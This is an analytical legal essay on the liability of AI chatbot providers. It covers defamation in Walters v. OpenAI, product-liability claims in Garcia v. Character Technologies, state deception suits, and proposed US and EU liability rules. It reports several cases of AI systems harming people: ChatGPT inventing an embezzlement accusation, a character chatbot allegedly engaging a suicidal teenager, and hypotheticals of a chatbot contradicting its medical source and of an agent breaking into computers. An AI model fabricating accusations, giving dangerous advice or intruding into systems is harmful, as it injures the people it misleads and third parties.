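Mark Walters, a radio host and gun-rights advocate in Georgia, lost on three of these elements. In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. After several failed attempts, ChatGPT produced a summary in which Walters was accused of embezzling the group's money. The real suit had nothing to do with any such accusation. Riehl was unusually well placed to doubt the summary because he sat on the foundation's board and Walters was one of its media spokesmen.

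Riehl doubted ChatGPT's answer. He knew from experience that ChatGPT invented things, and the version he was using only had information from before the lawsuit began. He testified that he had not believed the answer at first and had confirmed within 90 minutes that it was false, according to *Defamation in the AI Age*, a guide by the law firm Haynes Boone. OpenAI's terms also told users not to rely on output as "a sole source of truth", according to the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank.

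Walters sued anyway. In January 2024, Judge Tracie Cason of Gwinnett County Superior Court refused to dismiss the case, giving no reasons in her *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint*. After discovery, on May 19, 2025, she granted OpenAI summary judgment, a ruling that ends a case before trial because the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to decide. She gave three independent grounds.

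On meaning, Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as stating "actual facts" about Walters. Cason relied on the disclaimers, the cutoff date and Riehl's own experience. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* notes that the test allows the reader "time for reflection", which helped OpenAI because Riehl had used that time to check the output.

**Fault.** Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently. He argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing that it made things up. Judge Cason replied that this would amount to strict liability, because OpenAI "could not operate a large language model like ChatGPT at all" without being liable for every mistake. As a public figure, Walters also had to prove actual malice. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led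 the industry in its efforts to reduce errors, and Walters did not rebut him.

**Damage.** Walters conceded at his deposition that the output had not harmed him. He could not get punitive damages either, because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction or retraction, as the ABA Journal reports.

The result is clearly right, but it will help OpenAI less in other cases than its three grounds suggest. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, called the suit "terrible" but noted that if disclaimers alone could defeat a claim, there would be no more litigation of this kind. Cason did not hold that disclaimers alone are enough. A homeowner who asks about Larkfield has no inside knowledge and no reason to think about cutoff dates, and may not remember the disclaimers. If the homeowner believed the accusation and hired someone else, it would be odd to hold that no reasonable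 reader could have believed it. Tedone (2026), an English lawyer, adds that disclaimers may count for less as people come to trust AI more.

The negligence ruling also depends heavily on evidence that Walters failed to produce. A better-prepared claimant could hire an expert, compare OpenAI's error rates with its competitors' and identify a filter that OpenAI chose not to use. Goldman foresees a problem with such comparisons, because the largest company more or less sets the industry standard and will usually meet it, while a small company may not be able to afford to.

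Goldman also reads the order as implying that a company that takes steps against invented answers cannot have acted with actual malice. That would be too generous to the company in a case like Starbuck's, where the claimant says he had already warned it.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Two days after the *Walters* ruling, a federal judge in Florida allowed a different kind of claim to proceed. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell, had used Character.AI, an app that lets people talk to invented characters, and had allegedly become attached to one based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. He died by suicide. Garcia sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, and Google, alleging among other things that the app was a defective product. Her claims did not concern anyone's reputation, so she did not have to prove falsity, publication or actual malice.

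Product liability traditionally covers physical goods, and courts do not usually treat words or ideas as products. Judge Anne Conway therefore treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims concerned flaws in how it was built, but not where they concerned the "ideas or expressions" in it. Her examples of possible defects included the lack of age checks and of ways to report problems. She also found that the defendants owed a duty of care because they had released something that created a foreseeable risk they could control.

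Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls the distinction between the app and its ideas "nonsensical", because nobody can discuss the defects without discussing what the app does. This is too strong when applied to an age check, which works the same way whatever the characters talk about. But it is a serious objection to the central claim in many chatbot cases. If the alleged defect is that a character answered a suicidal teenager affectionately instead of ending the conversation, the design and the words are nearly the same thing.

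Goldman also argued that an app can't be defective for lacking an age check, because the First Amendment forbids the government from requiring one. That was arguable in May 2025. The next month, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites, so the First Amendment does not forbid all such requirements.

Conway let Garcia proceed against Google as a component maker. Garcia alleged that Google had invented the underlying model, helped to integrate it into the app and supplied the computing. Goldman worries that any developer could become strictly liable for whatever other companies build with its model, but Garcia's allegations described a developer that had taken a substantial part in the integration. A developer that merely sells the maker of a home-repair app access to its model would have a better defense.

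Conway dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, finding that the companies' conduct was not outrageous enough. She let most of the other claims proceed, including one that the company had deceived users by offering characters labeled "Psychologist" and "Therapist".

No jury heard the case. Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle *Garcia* and other suits over harm to minors, according to the *January 2026 Tech Litigation Roundup* (2026) from Tech Justice Law Project, a group involved in the litigation. Moen reports that the settled cases were dismissed in October 2026 and that Character.AI has a bankruptcy case. Conway's ruling addressed only whether Garcia's allegations, if true, would state a claim, and no appeals court has reviewed it.

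### Defects, warnings and causes

American states use two main tests for a defective design. One compares the product with what an ordinary consumer would expect of it. The other weighs the design's risks against its benefits, and usually requires the claimant to describe a safer, reasonable alternative. For a chatbot, the alternative might be a version that stops playing a character or alerts a parent when a user mentions self-harm.

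The claimant must then show that the alternative design would have made a difference. Experts can test this by running the recorded conversation through both versions of the system many times, which provides evidence that is unavailable after a car crash. If the original encourages self-harm in 30 runs out of 100 and the alternative does so in one, the design probably mattered. The comparison gets weaker as the conversation goes on, since a different reply would have led the user to write something different.

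A failure-to-warn claim concerns dangers that users would not recognize. The disclaimers that helped OpenAI in *Walters* told users that answers might be wrong. They would do little to warn a parent that a child could become dependent on a chatbot. Garcia alleged that she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known the danger, and Conway accepted this as enough at that stage. Goldman asks whether a parent who never used the app would have seen a warning, which would be a good question for a trial.

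Causation is the defendants' strongest argument in suicide cases. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a free act that breaks the link between earlier carelessness and the death, with exceptions, such as when the defendant had a duty to prevent it. OpenAI's defense in *Raine* relies on the boy's earlier risk factors and the chatbot's repeated referrals to help. The counterargument is that safeguards for vulnerable users are meant to protect people who already have risk factors, so their vulnerability alone cannot defeat the claim.

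A 2026 discussion in *Psychiatric Times* cites *Commonwealth v. Carter*, the 2017 case in which a Massachusetts judge convicted a young woman of involuntary manslaughter for encouraging a friend's suicide. The case is useful against the argument that words can never cause a suicide. It is less useful for proving fault, because Carter knew whom she was writing to and what he was about to do, while an AI company may have had no person following the conversation.

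Misuse can also defeat or reduce a claim, but mainly when the company could not have foreseen it. According to Claims Journal, the family's lawyer in *Raine* says OpenAI blames Adam for breaking its terms of use. A ban in those terms is weak evidence that the misuse was unforeseeable, since a company usually prohibits something because it expects people to try it. The defense is much stronger when an adult disguised a request to get around the safeguards. When a user attacks somebody else, as in the Florida State University shooting, the claimant must also show that the company owed a duty to people it had no dealings with.

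### What the company said about its own product

State attorneys general have found a claim that depends less on what an injured person must prove. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* reports that the suit makes ten claims, including deceptive practices, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, and seeks up to $10,000 for each violation. On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits in their own courts.

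*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that those eight suits mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety. The states cite the age rating of 12 or 13 and over that OpenAI gave its app, and a pledge of computing power for safety research that they say it did not keep. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent. Iowa added a count about testing autonomous agents.

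As with Virginia's claim about Grok's safety, Section 230 should not protect OpenAI's own advertising. A state enforcing a consumer protection law has to show that the company's claims were likely to mislead ordinary consumers about something that mattered to them. It does not usually have to prove that a particular answer caused a particular injury.

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) quotes Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" and describes advertisements in which ChatGPT helps run a 2,000-acre farm. It alleges that these advertisements do not mention that ChatGPT can be wrong. This makes the defense that worked in *Walters* harder to use, because a company will have more difficulty persuading judges to assume that users have read its warnings if its advertisements encouraged the same users to trust the product.

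The states still have to prove their case. Courts treat vague praise as "puffery", which no sensible buyer relies on, and "safety is core to our mission" may count as puffery. An assurance to parents that teenagers are safe by default is more specific and easier to test. OpenAI can point to its parental controls and break reminders, and it responded to the October suits that "no system can be perfect", according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

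Section 230 can still bar a claim that is framed as one about advertising. In the suit over fraudulent cryptocurrency apps, the plaintiffs said Google had advertised its app store as safe, but a California judge held that the immunity barred their claims. Other people had made those apps, however, whereas OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Florida's negligence and strict liability counts are more vulnerable to Section 230 than its deception count, because they depend more directly on what ChatGPT wrote.

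Before the October suits, Calvert (2026) predicted in *Why Regulate Chatbots?* that other plaintiffs would use Florida's complaint as a playbook. The approach had already put pressure on Meta, which agreed in August to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over children's safety (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). The settlement shows that these suits can be expensive for defendants, but not that the legal theory is correct. Penalties also go to the state, so a bereaved family would normally still have to bring its own case.

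### The First Amendment defense

The First Amendment limits what courts can punish as well as what legislatures can ban, because a damages award is also an act of government. This is why public figures have to prove actual malice. The First Amendment could protect much generated output even if Section 230 protected none, because Section 230 depends on who supplied the words, while the First Amendment depends mostly on their content. If a chatbot advises a homeowner to get a second quote because Larkfield's prices seem high, Larkfield would lose a lawsuit even if the provider admitted to being the author, because the statement is an opinion.

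AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* recounts Character Technologies' argument that courts have consistently dismissed negligence and product claims over harmful speech, including speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide. *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991) supports this argument. In that case, two people became severely ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, and the Ninth Circuit held that the publisher was not liable for the book's errors. The court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. A chatbot that discusses mushrooms in general resembles the encyclopedia, but one that looks at a user's photograph and tells them the mushroom is safe to eat seems closer to the chart.

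Conway was "not prepared to hold" that Character.AI's output was speech "at this stage", and said the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech. Goldman called this doubt "unambiguously wrong" because speech consists of words strung together. FIRE, a free-speech group, asked higher courts to step in immediately. EFF argued in a brief with the Center for Democracy and Technology that output can reflect the expressive choices of developers and users, and that users have a right to receive information. It warned that if the government could treat output as unprotected, it could ban chatbots that criticized it.

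The critics are right that the output is speech, but that settles less than both sides assumed. Fraud and libel are also speech, and courts regularly hold people liable for them. If Conway had accepted that the output was speech, she would still have had to decide whether Garcia's claims about age checks or misleading "therapists" punished protected expression.

The defense can also weaken a company's position in other cases. Character Technologies relied on its listeners' rights instead of its own right to speak. Goldman suggests it did so because a company that does not claim to be the speaker can still deny being the publisher in a defamation case. An AI provider that argues in one case that the output is its own protected expression will have trouble arguing in another that the same output came from "another information content provider".

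### Europe drops the question of fault

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive requires an injured person to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the company was careless. Adopted in 2024, the directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. A company remains responsible for defects introduced by updates under its control.

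Walters's argument that it was wrong to release a system known to make mistakes would still not automatically succeed, because a product is defective only if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. But OpenAI's evidence that its efforts led the industry would carry less weight, because the test concerns the product rather than the developer's efforts.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and certain damage to property and data. It does not cover damage to reputation, and only natural persons can claim, so it would not help Larkfield or the Munich publishers. Its preamble states that information is not a product. In a 2021 case under the old directive, a newspaper's health column had told readers to leave a horseradish poultice on for hours instead of minutes, and the EU Court of Justice held that this did not make the newspaper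 a defective product. European courts will therefore have to draw a line like Conway's between an app and the ideas in it.

### Do these requirements filter out weak claims?

The requirements an injured person must meet seem to limit providers' liability well, if the measure is who wins. Walters was falsely accused of a crime in writing and still lost on three separate grounds. The requirements for fault and damage make it unlikely that providers would have to pay for every wrong sentence, which is the outcome supporters of immunity fear most.

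The requirements of proof defeat weak claims too late. Black notes in *OpenAI Wins Dismissal of Lawsuit Alleging ChatGPT Generated Defamation* that *Walters* lasted almost two years. The fact that should have ended the case, that Walters had suffered no harm, came out only at his deposition. By Goldman's count, OpenAI had at least six lawyers from three firms on the case. OpenAI can afford that. But suppose, with invented numbers, that a claim has one chance in 50 of winning $1 million, so that it is worth $20,000 on average, and that defeating it costs $300,000. A small provider that cannot recover its legal fees would save money by paying the claimant $100,000 to settle, even though it would almost certainly win in court.

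The expense of litigation also stops good claims. A firm like Larkfield would need an expert on language models to prove negligence, and might spend more on the expert than it had lost in canceled jobs. Immunity would spare the provider the expense of litigation by barring Larkfield's claim, however strong it was.

Many states already have a more precise tool, anti-SLAPP laws, which let people sued over speech on public issues ask a judge to test the claim early and often let them recover their legal fees. Daily Journal's *AI defamation suits test anti-SLAPP shields and speaker rights* discusses how these laws might apply to AI companies. The laws vary widely, federal courts disagree about whether to apply them, and a company that invokes one may have to present the output as its own speech. Still, a judge could have ended Walters's case in weeks by asking him at the outset what harm he had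 suffered.

Such early tests would help much less in a case like *Garcia*. A death is clearly a serious injury, and whether the design caused it depends on chat records, internal tests and expert opinion that emerge only through discovery. Such a case is expensive because causation is hard to determine, so a rule that ended it sooner would mostly do so without determining whether the design caused the death.

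## What liability protections have been proposed for AI providers?

A legislator who wants to protect AI providers has to decide who gets the protection, which harms it covers, what a provider must do to earn it, and how strong it is. An immunity ends the claim. A presumption of due care lets the claim go ahead, but the court starts by assuming the provider was careful. A cap on damages doesn't affect whether the provider is liable, but it limits how much the provider pays.

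As of December 2026, Congress had not passed a law granting or denying AI providers liability protection. California considered near-total immunity in 2025 but ended up with a modest rule about evidence.

### Bills that would deny protection

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the simplest proposal, the *No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act* (2023), in June 2023. It would have removed Section 230 immunity for any civil claim or criminal charge if the underlying conduct "involves the use or provision of generative artificial intelligence" by the service. Only subsection (c)(2)(A), on good-faith removal of content, would still have applied. The bill created no new liability, so Larkfield Roofing would still have had to prove libel, but the AI provider could not have ended the case by arguing that someone else was the author.

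The word "involves" made the bill too broad. X uses generative AI to moderate its users' posts, and in *Ryan v. X Corp.* it kept its immunity. Under the bill, someone libeled by an ordinary user could have argued that the claim involved X's AI because the AI had reviewed the post and left it up. That would have given X a reason not to moderate with AI, the kind of incentive Congress passed Section 230 to remove. The bill also didn't distinguish between quoting and inventing, so a chatbot would have lost its immunity for repeating a customer's review word for word as well as for making up a lawsuit.

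TechFreedom's *Eliminating Section 230 for AI puts all user generated content at risk* describes a letter against the bill from a coalition that included the American Civil Liberties Union and Americans for Prosperity. The coalition warned that the bill oversimplified the issue and threatened free expression and content moderation. The warning was justified, but limiting the waiver to information generated by the service's own system would have addressed most of it by leaving ordinary hosting unaffected. Senator Ted Cruz blocked the bill with an objection, as Nolan reports, and it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

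Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin tried a different approach in September 2025. Their *AI LEAD Act* (2025) would give injured people a new federal claim against AI developers, on any of four grounds:

- the developer designed the system carelessly;
- it gave inadequate instructions or warnings;
- the system did not live up to an express promise;
- the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous, even if the developer had taken "all possible care".

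Under the bill, an AI system that violated a safety regulation would automatically be considered defective with respect to the risks the regulation addresses. Complying with a regulation would count in the developer's favor but would not settle the case. Companies could not use their terms of service to waive users' rights under the bill.

A deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. It would also take on the liability of a developer that was insolvent or beyond the court's reach. According to Outlook Business, India's government is reviewing AI companies' liability as it plans an AI law, and some experts there want liability shared among everyone involved.

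Unlike most product liability law, the bill counts "financial or reputational injury" as harm. Larkfield apparently could not sue for it, though its owner might be able to, because the bill lists only government attorneys, individuals and classes of individuals as able to sue. Leaving out companies may be a drafting error, since the bill's definition of "claimant" includes them. Strict liability for reputational harm would conflict with the First Amendment, which requires some fault in most libel cases.

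The AI LEAD Act does not mention Section 230. A witness told the Senate Commerce Committee that legislation from Hawley and Durbin would make clear that the immunity does not cover generative AI, and urged Congress to act before lower courts extended *Zeran* to it. If the witness meant this bill, that description overstated what it does. Section 230 can bar federal civil claims as well as state ones, so a provider could invoke it against the claim the bill would create, and a court would have to decide whether Congress had meant to override the immunity. Congress could solve this problem by adding one sentence about Section 230 to the bill.

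The AI LEAD Act would apply to any suit filed after it became law, even over an earlier injury. Barnes & Thornburg's *New federal legislation proposes product liability standards for AI systems*, a law firm's summary, raises concerns about fairness and due process. The bill also seems to define an AI system broadly enough to include a spreadsheet that forecasts sales. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act*, the sponsors' summary, emphasizes that the bill does not tell companies which steps to take. A general duty of care goes out of date much more slowly than a technical standard. The bill had not moved beyond introduction by August 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act*, a tracking page.

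In December 2025, ten senators from both parties, led by Lindsey Graham and including Durbin and Hawley, introduced the *Sunset Section 230 Act* (2025). The bill would repeal all of Section 230 two years after enactment to let people harmed online sue, according to the Office of Senator Dick Durbin's *Durbin, Graham Introduce Bill To Sunset Section 230 Immunity For Tech Companies* (2025).

Repeal would greatly affect message boards and social networks but change little for a provider whose model generates a false accusation, since that provider probably has no immunity now. Experts cited by The Washington Times (2026) warn that platforms would either remove too much or give up moderating, much the same choice that *Cubby* and *Stratton Oakmont* presented. Quiver Quantitative's *Sunset Section 230 Act* listed no action on the bill beyond committee referral as of June 2026.

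These bills will lapse when the new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, unless the current Congress passes them first. Democrats will then control both chambers (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*), with a 56 to 44 majority in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Company liability is among their priorities, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

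Two earlier proposals suggest what lawmakers might introduce. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House Democrat's draft that would make it easier to sue AI developers. A bipartisan group of senators wants makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability when someone misuses the models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

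Senators also discussed a "duty of care" in September that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). The draft would override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Depending on its wording, it could also displace some ordinary negligence claims, which come from state law. Despite the new duty, injured people could then have fewer rights than they do now.

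### Bills that would grant protection

Republican Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the *RISE Act of 2025* (2025) to protect AI developers from liability when licensed professionals use their products. California's SB 813, which the state Senate Judiciary Committee analyzes in *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), began as a liability shield for certified AI systems. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444) would protect developers of very large models from liability for disasters.

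| Proposal | Who is protected | Which harms | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE Act | Developers | Errors in a professional's work for a client | Publish how the system works and its known limits, and keep this current | Immunity, except for recklessness or willful misconduct |
| SB 813, March 2025 | Anyone sued over a certified system | Personal injury and property damage | Certification by a private body | Immunity, except for intentional misconduct |
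| SB 813, as amended in spring 2025 | Developers of certified systems | Personal injury and property damage | Certification by a private body | Rebuttable presumption of due care |
| SB 813, as signed in 2026 | Any defendant with a qualifying audit | Any harm | A voluntary audit | The audit counts as evidence |
| SB 3444 | Developers of the largest models | 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage | Publish and follow a safety protocol, and publish a report | Immunity, except for intentional or reckless harm |

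The RISE Act relies on professionals to catch an AI model's mistakes. *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), from the Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, says that doctors, lawyers and other professionals would remain responsible for the advice they give. To help them, a developer would have to publish a model card, which describes the system's training data, test results and limits. It would also have to publish the system's hidden instructions and the guidance it gave the people who rated answers during training. It could redact trade secrets only if they had nothing to do with safety.

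The developer would have 30 days to update these documents after releasing a new version or discovering a serious new failure. If it missed the deadline, it would lose its immunity only for harm the delay caused.

But disclosure does not make a product safe. The bill's definition of "error" includes false output that a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm. A developer could therefore be careless, describe the resulting weakness accurately and keep its immunity. A busy doctor may also be unable to spot a mistake that the developer could have prevented cheaply. The best reply to these objections is that a doctor who has read an honest description can choose a different product, but patients don't get that choice. The bill would have applied from December 1, 2025. It was still in committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025*.

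The first version of SB 813 offered much more protection. If a private body had certified an AI system, nobody would have been liable for injuries it caused unless they had acted intentionally. The California Senate Judiciary Committee gave the example of a company that puts cars with certified self-driving software on the road despite noticing serious safety problems in the software. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the developer. The rule would also have discouraged companies from looking for dangers, because knowing about them might help prove intent.

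The committee's analysis also identified a risk of capture, in which the regulated companies come to control the regulator. Certifying bodies would compete for customers, who might prefer an easy test. Each body would audit its own independence from the industry. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, hoped to become a certifier itself. Academic supporters answered that independent experts could revise standards much faster than a government agency could.

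The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent injured people, argued that the immunity was unnecessary because a court can already consider whether a company followed a good standard, and following a poor one should not excuse the company. This argument is convincing, and the law California eventually passed takes the same approach.

In spring 2025 the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the immunity with a presumption of due care, which a claimant could overcome with contrary evidence. The presumption offered much less protection than it sounds, because someone who sues for negligence already has to prove a lack of care. A committee held the bill back that May, according to BillTrack50, a legislative tracker.

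California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a rewritten version of SB 813 on September 9, 2026. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit that follows the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. Failing to meet those standards does not by itself make a company liable. The scheme is voluntary and takes effect on January 1, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney. The state has until 2028 to set its criteria for auditors, so courts may not see many of these audits for some time.

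SB 3444 covers only disasters in which someone uses a model to make or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or in which a model acts alone in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. The developer would write its own safety protocol, and nobody outside the company would have to approve it. Because of the bill's threshold, a careless developer could be liable if its model killed 99 people but immune if it killed 100. Requiring insurance or limiting damages would address any argument from supporters that no company can pay for a catastrophe on that scale, without leaving the victims with nothing.

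OpenAI supported Illinois bill SB3444, which critics called unusually permissive, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*. The bill missed its committee deadline and went back to the Assignments Committee on May 22, 2026 (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). A competing bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), would make developers liable for defective designs and inadequate warnings.

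Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that Illinois instead enacted SB 315, signed on July 6, 2026, becoming the first state to require outside safety audits of the most advanced models. The law also overrides local AI rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). State agencies will enforce it, and it gives injured people no new right to sue, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. They would have to rely on existing law, though an audit report could be useful evidence.

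### State laws against blaming the AI

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. Utah adopted a similar rule in 2024, but only for violations of its consumer protection laws.

AB 316 bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, but it does not make anyone automatically liable. A defendant can still argue that the system did not cause the injury, that nobody could have foreseen it or that somebody else was partly to blame. A state law also cannot take away a federal immunity, so a provider with a good Section 230 defense would keep it. The rule matters most for agents. If an agent broke into another company's computers, its developer could not escape a California negligence claim merely because no employee had told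 the agent to do it.

Laws can also target a single kind of harm. *Section 230 in the Era of Generative AI*, from the center-right think tank American Action Forum, favors this approach over changing Section 230 for all generated content. Another California law, AB 621, imposes liability on companies that provide services to deepfake pornography sites, but gives them 30 days to stop, according to DLA Piper (2025). A narrow law like this is easier to write well, though it doesn't help people who suffer other kinds of harm.

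### Four designs and one dangerous answer

Suppose a woman who takes a blood thinner asks a chatbot whether she can also take ibuprofen for back pain. The system retrieves a medical page that warns against combining the two, but answers that the combination is safe. She follows the advice, suffers internal bleeding and loses $200,000 in medical costs and wages. Four designs for liability protection would produce different results in her case.

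| Design | Who pays | What the provider would probably change |
|---|---|---|
| Section 230 extended to generated content | The woman and her health insurer | Little, beyond protecting its reputation |
| Protection only for faithful quotation and summary | The provider, if she proves her claim under ordinary law | Quote more, and check answers against their sources |
| Negligence with a compliance defense | The provider, if she can show carelessness despite its compliance; otherwise the woman and her health insurer | Meet the standard, but perhaps do no more |
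| Strict liability with compulsory insurance | The provider's insurer | Whatever lowers the premium |

If her doctor had asked the chatbot and passed on its answer, the RISE Act would give immunity to a developer that had met the bill's conditions. The doctor or the doctor's malpractice insurer would then pay.

**Extending Section 230.** American Action Forum describes an option in which Congress would declare that AI providers are not liable for content that users direct their models to generate. The meaning of "direct" would be disputed. The woman directed the chatbot to answer her question, but not to say something false. If the law covered only falsehoods that users had requested, the provider could be sued over the medical answer but not over the polished lie about Larkfield.

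A broader version would give providers the early dismissals they want, but it would also prevent her lawyers from finding out whether other patients had received the same answer and whether the provider knew. Discovery can uncover internal messages that contradict a company's own reports. Supporters could reply that regulators can require companies to report dangerous incidents, but those reports would contain only what the company noticed and chose to include.

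**Protecting only faithful quotation and summary.** This proposal would turn the distinction between copying and composing into a clear statutory rule. Part of the rule may already exist, since courts have protected search snippets. The provider would have no protection for the ibuprofen answer because the answer contradicted its source. If the page had wrongly said the combination was safe, the provider would be immune, and the woman would have to sue the page's publisher. She might well lose, as the readers of the mushroom encyclopedia did in *Winter*.

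A provider could therefore avoid liability by faithfully repeating a dangerous website. The law could reduce this problem by requiring a visible link to the source and ending the protection if the provider kept using a page after learning that it was dangerous. Deciding whether a summary is faithful could also be expensive. A judge could limit the cost by ordering the provider to produce the answer and the retrieved page at the start of the case, since comparing two short texts does not take months of discovery. The judge should compare what the texts mean, since an accurate extract can still mislead.

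**Negligence with a compliance defense.** Suppose an expert body requires medical chatbots to pass a test on 5,000 common drug combinations, and this one passed. If passing gave the provider complete immunity, the woman would lose even if the provider had ignored ten complaints about ibuprofen. If passing created only a presumption of due care, she could use those complaints to rebut that presumption.

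The standard might soon be out of date. For example, a test of single questions would miss the errors of a newer assistant that remembers a user's prescriptions and reorders them. Large companies might also shape the test around what their products already do. The final version of SB 813 partly addresses these problems. It requires the state to consider auditors' independence and review its criteria regularly, and it bars auditors from accepting fees that depend on the result. But the company still chooses and pays its auditor, and engineers from competing AI companies sit on the working groups that help identify the standards.

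Excluding those engineers would mean losing their knowledge of how the systems fail. It seems better to let them contribute but treat compliance with the standard only as evidence, so that a weak standard cannot defeat a strong claim. A clear test may also help small providers, which would at least know what a court was likely to expect of them.

**Compulsory insurance.** In 2024, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed requiring AI developers to carry insurance, mainly for catastrophic risks. The requirement could also cover everyday injuries, much as drivers must insure their cars. If the law also imposed strict liability, the woman would not have to prove carelessness, but she would still have to prove that the answer caused her bleeding.

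How much safer the chatbot became would depend on what the insurer could observe. In a made-up example, 40 such injuries a year at $200,000 each would cost $8 million, and an insurer might charge $10 million to cover them. A $1 million check that prevented half the injuries would cut expected claims by $4 million. The provider has a financial reason to pay for the check if it lowers the premium by more than $1 million, and for that the insurer has to see and trust the test results.

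Insurers have little claims history for AI, and providers replace their models every few months. Premiums might therefore be mostly guesswork, and cautious insurers could charge more than small companies can afford. A shared insurance pool could cover those companies until insurers had better data. Insurers also tend to settle quietly, so the public might learn even less than it does from lawsuits. The law could require insurers to report each claim, without the patient's name, to a public register.

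Strict liability would also encourage providers to refuse all medical questions, even those they could answer well. Abiri cites a similar argument that strict liability for harmful speech deters valuable speech. This is a good reason to limit the design to physical injuries and keep requiring fault for libel.

A cap on damages could make the largest risks insurable. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the total liability of American nuclear plant operators and requires them to carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident. None of the AI bills described here includes such a cap. A cap would make no difference for an injury costing $200,000, but after a disaster it could leave victims or taxpayers to cover everything above the limit.
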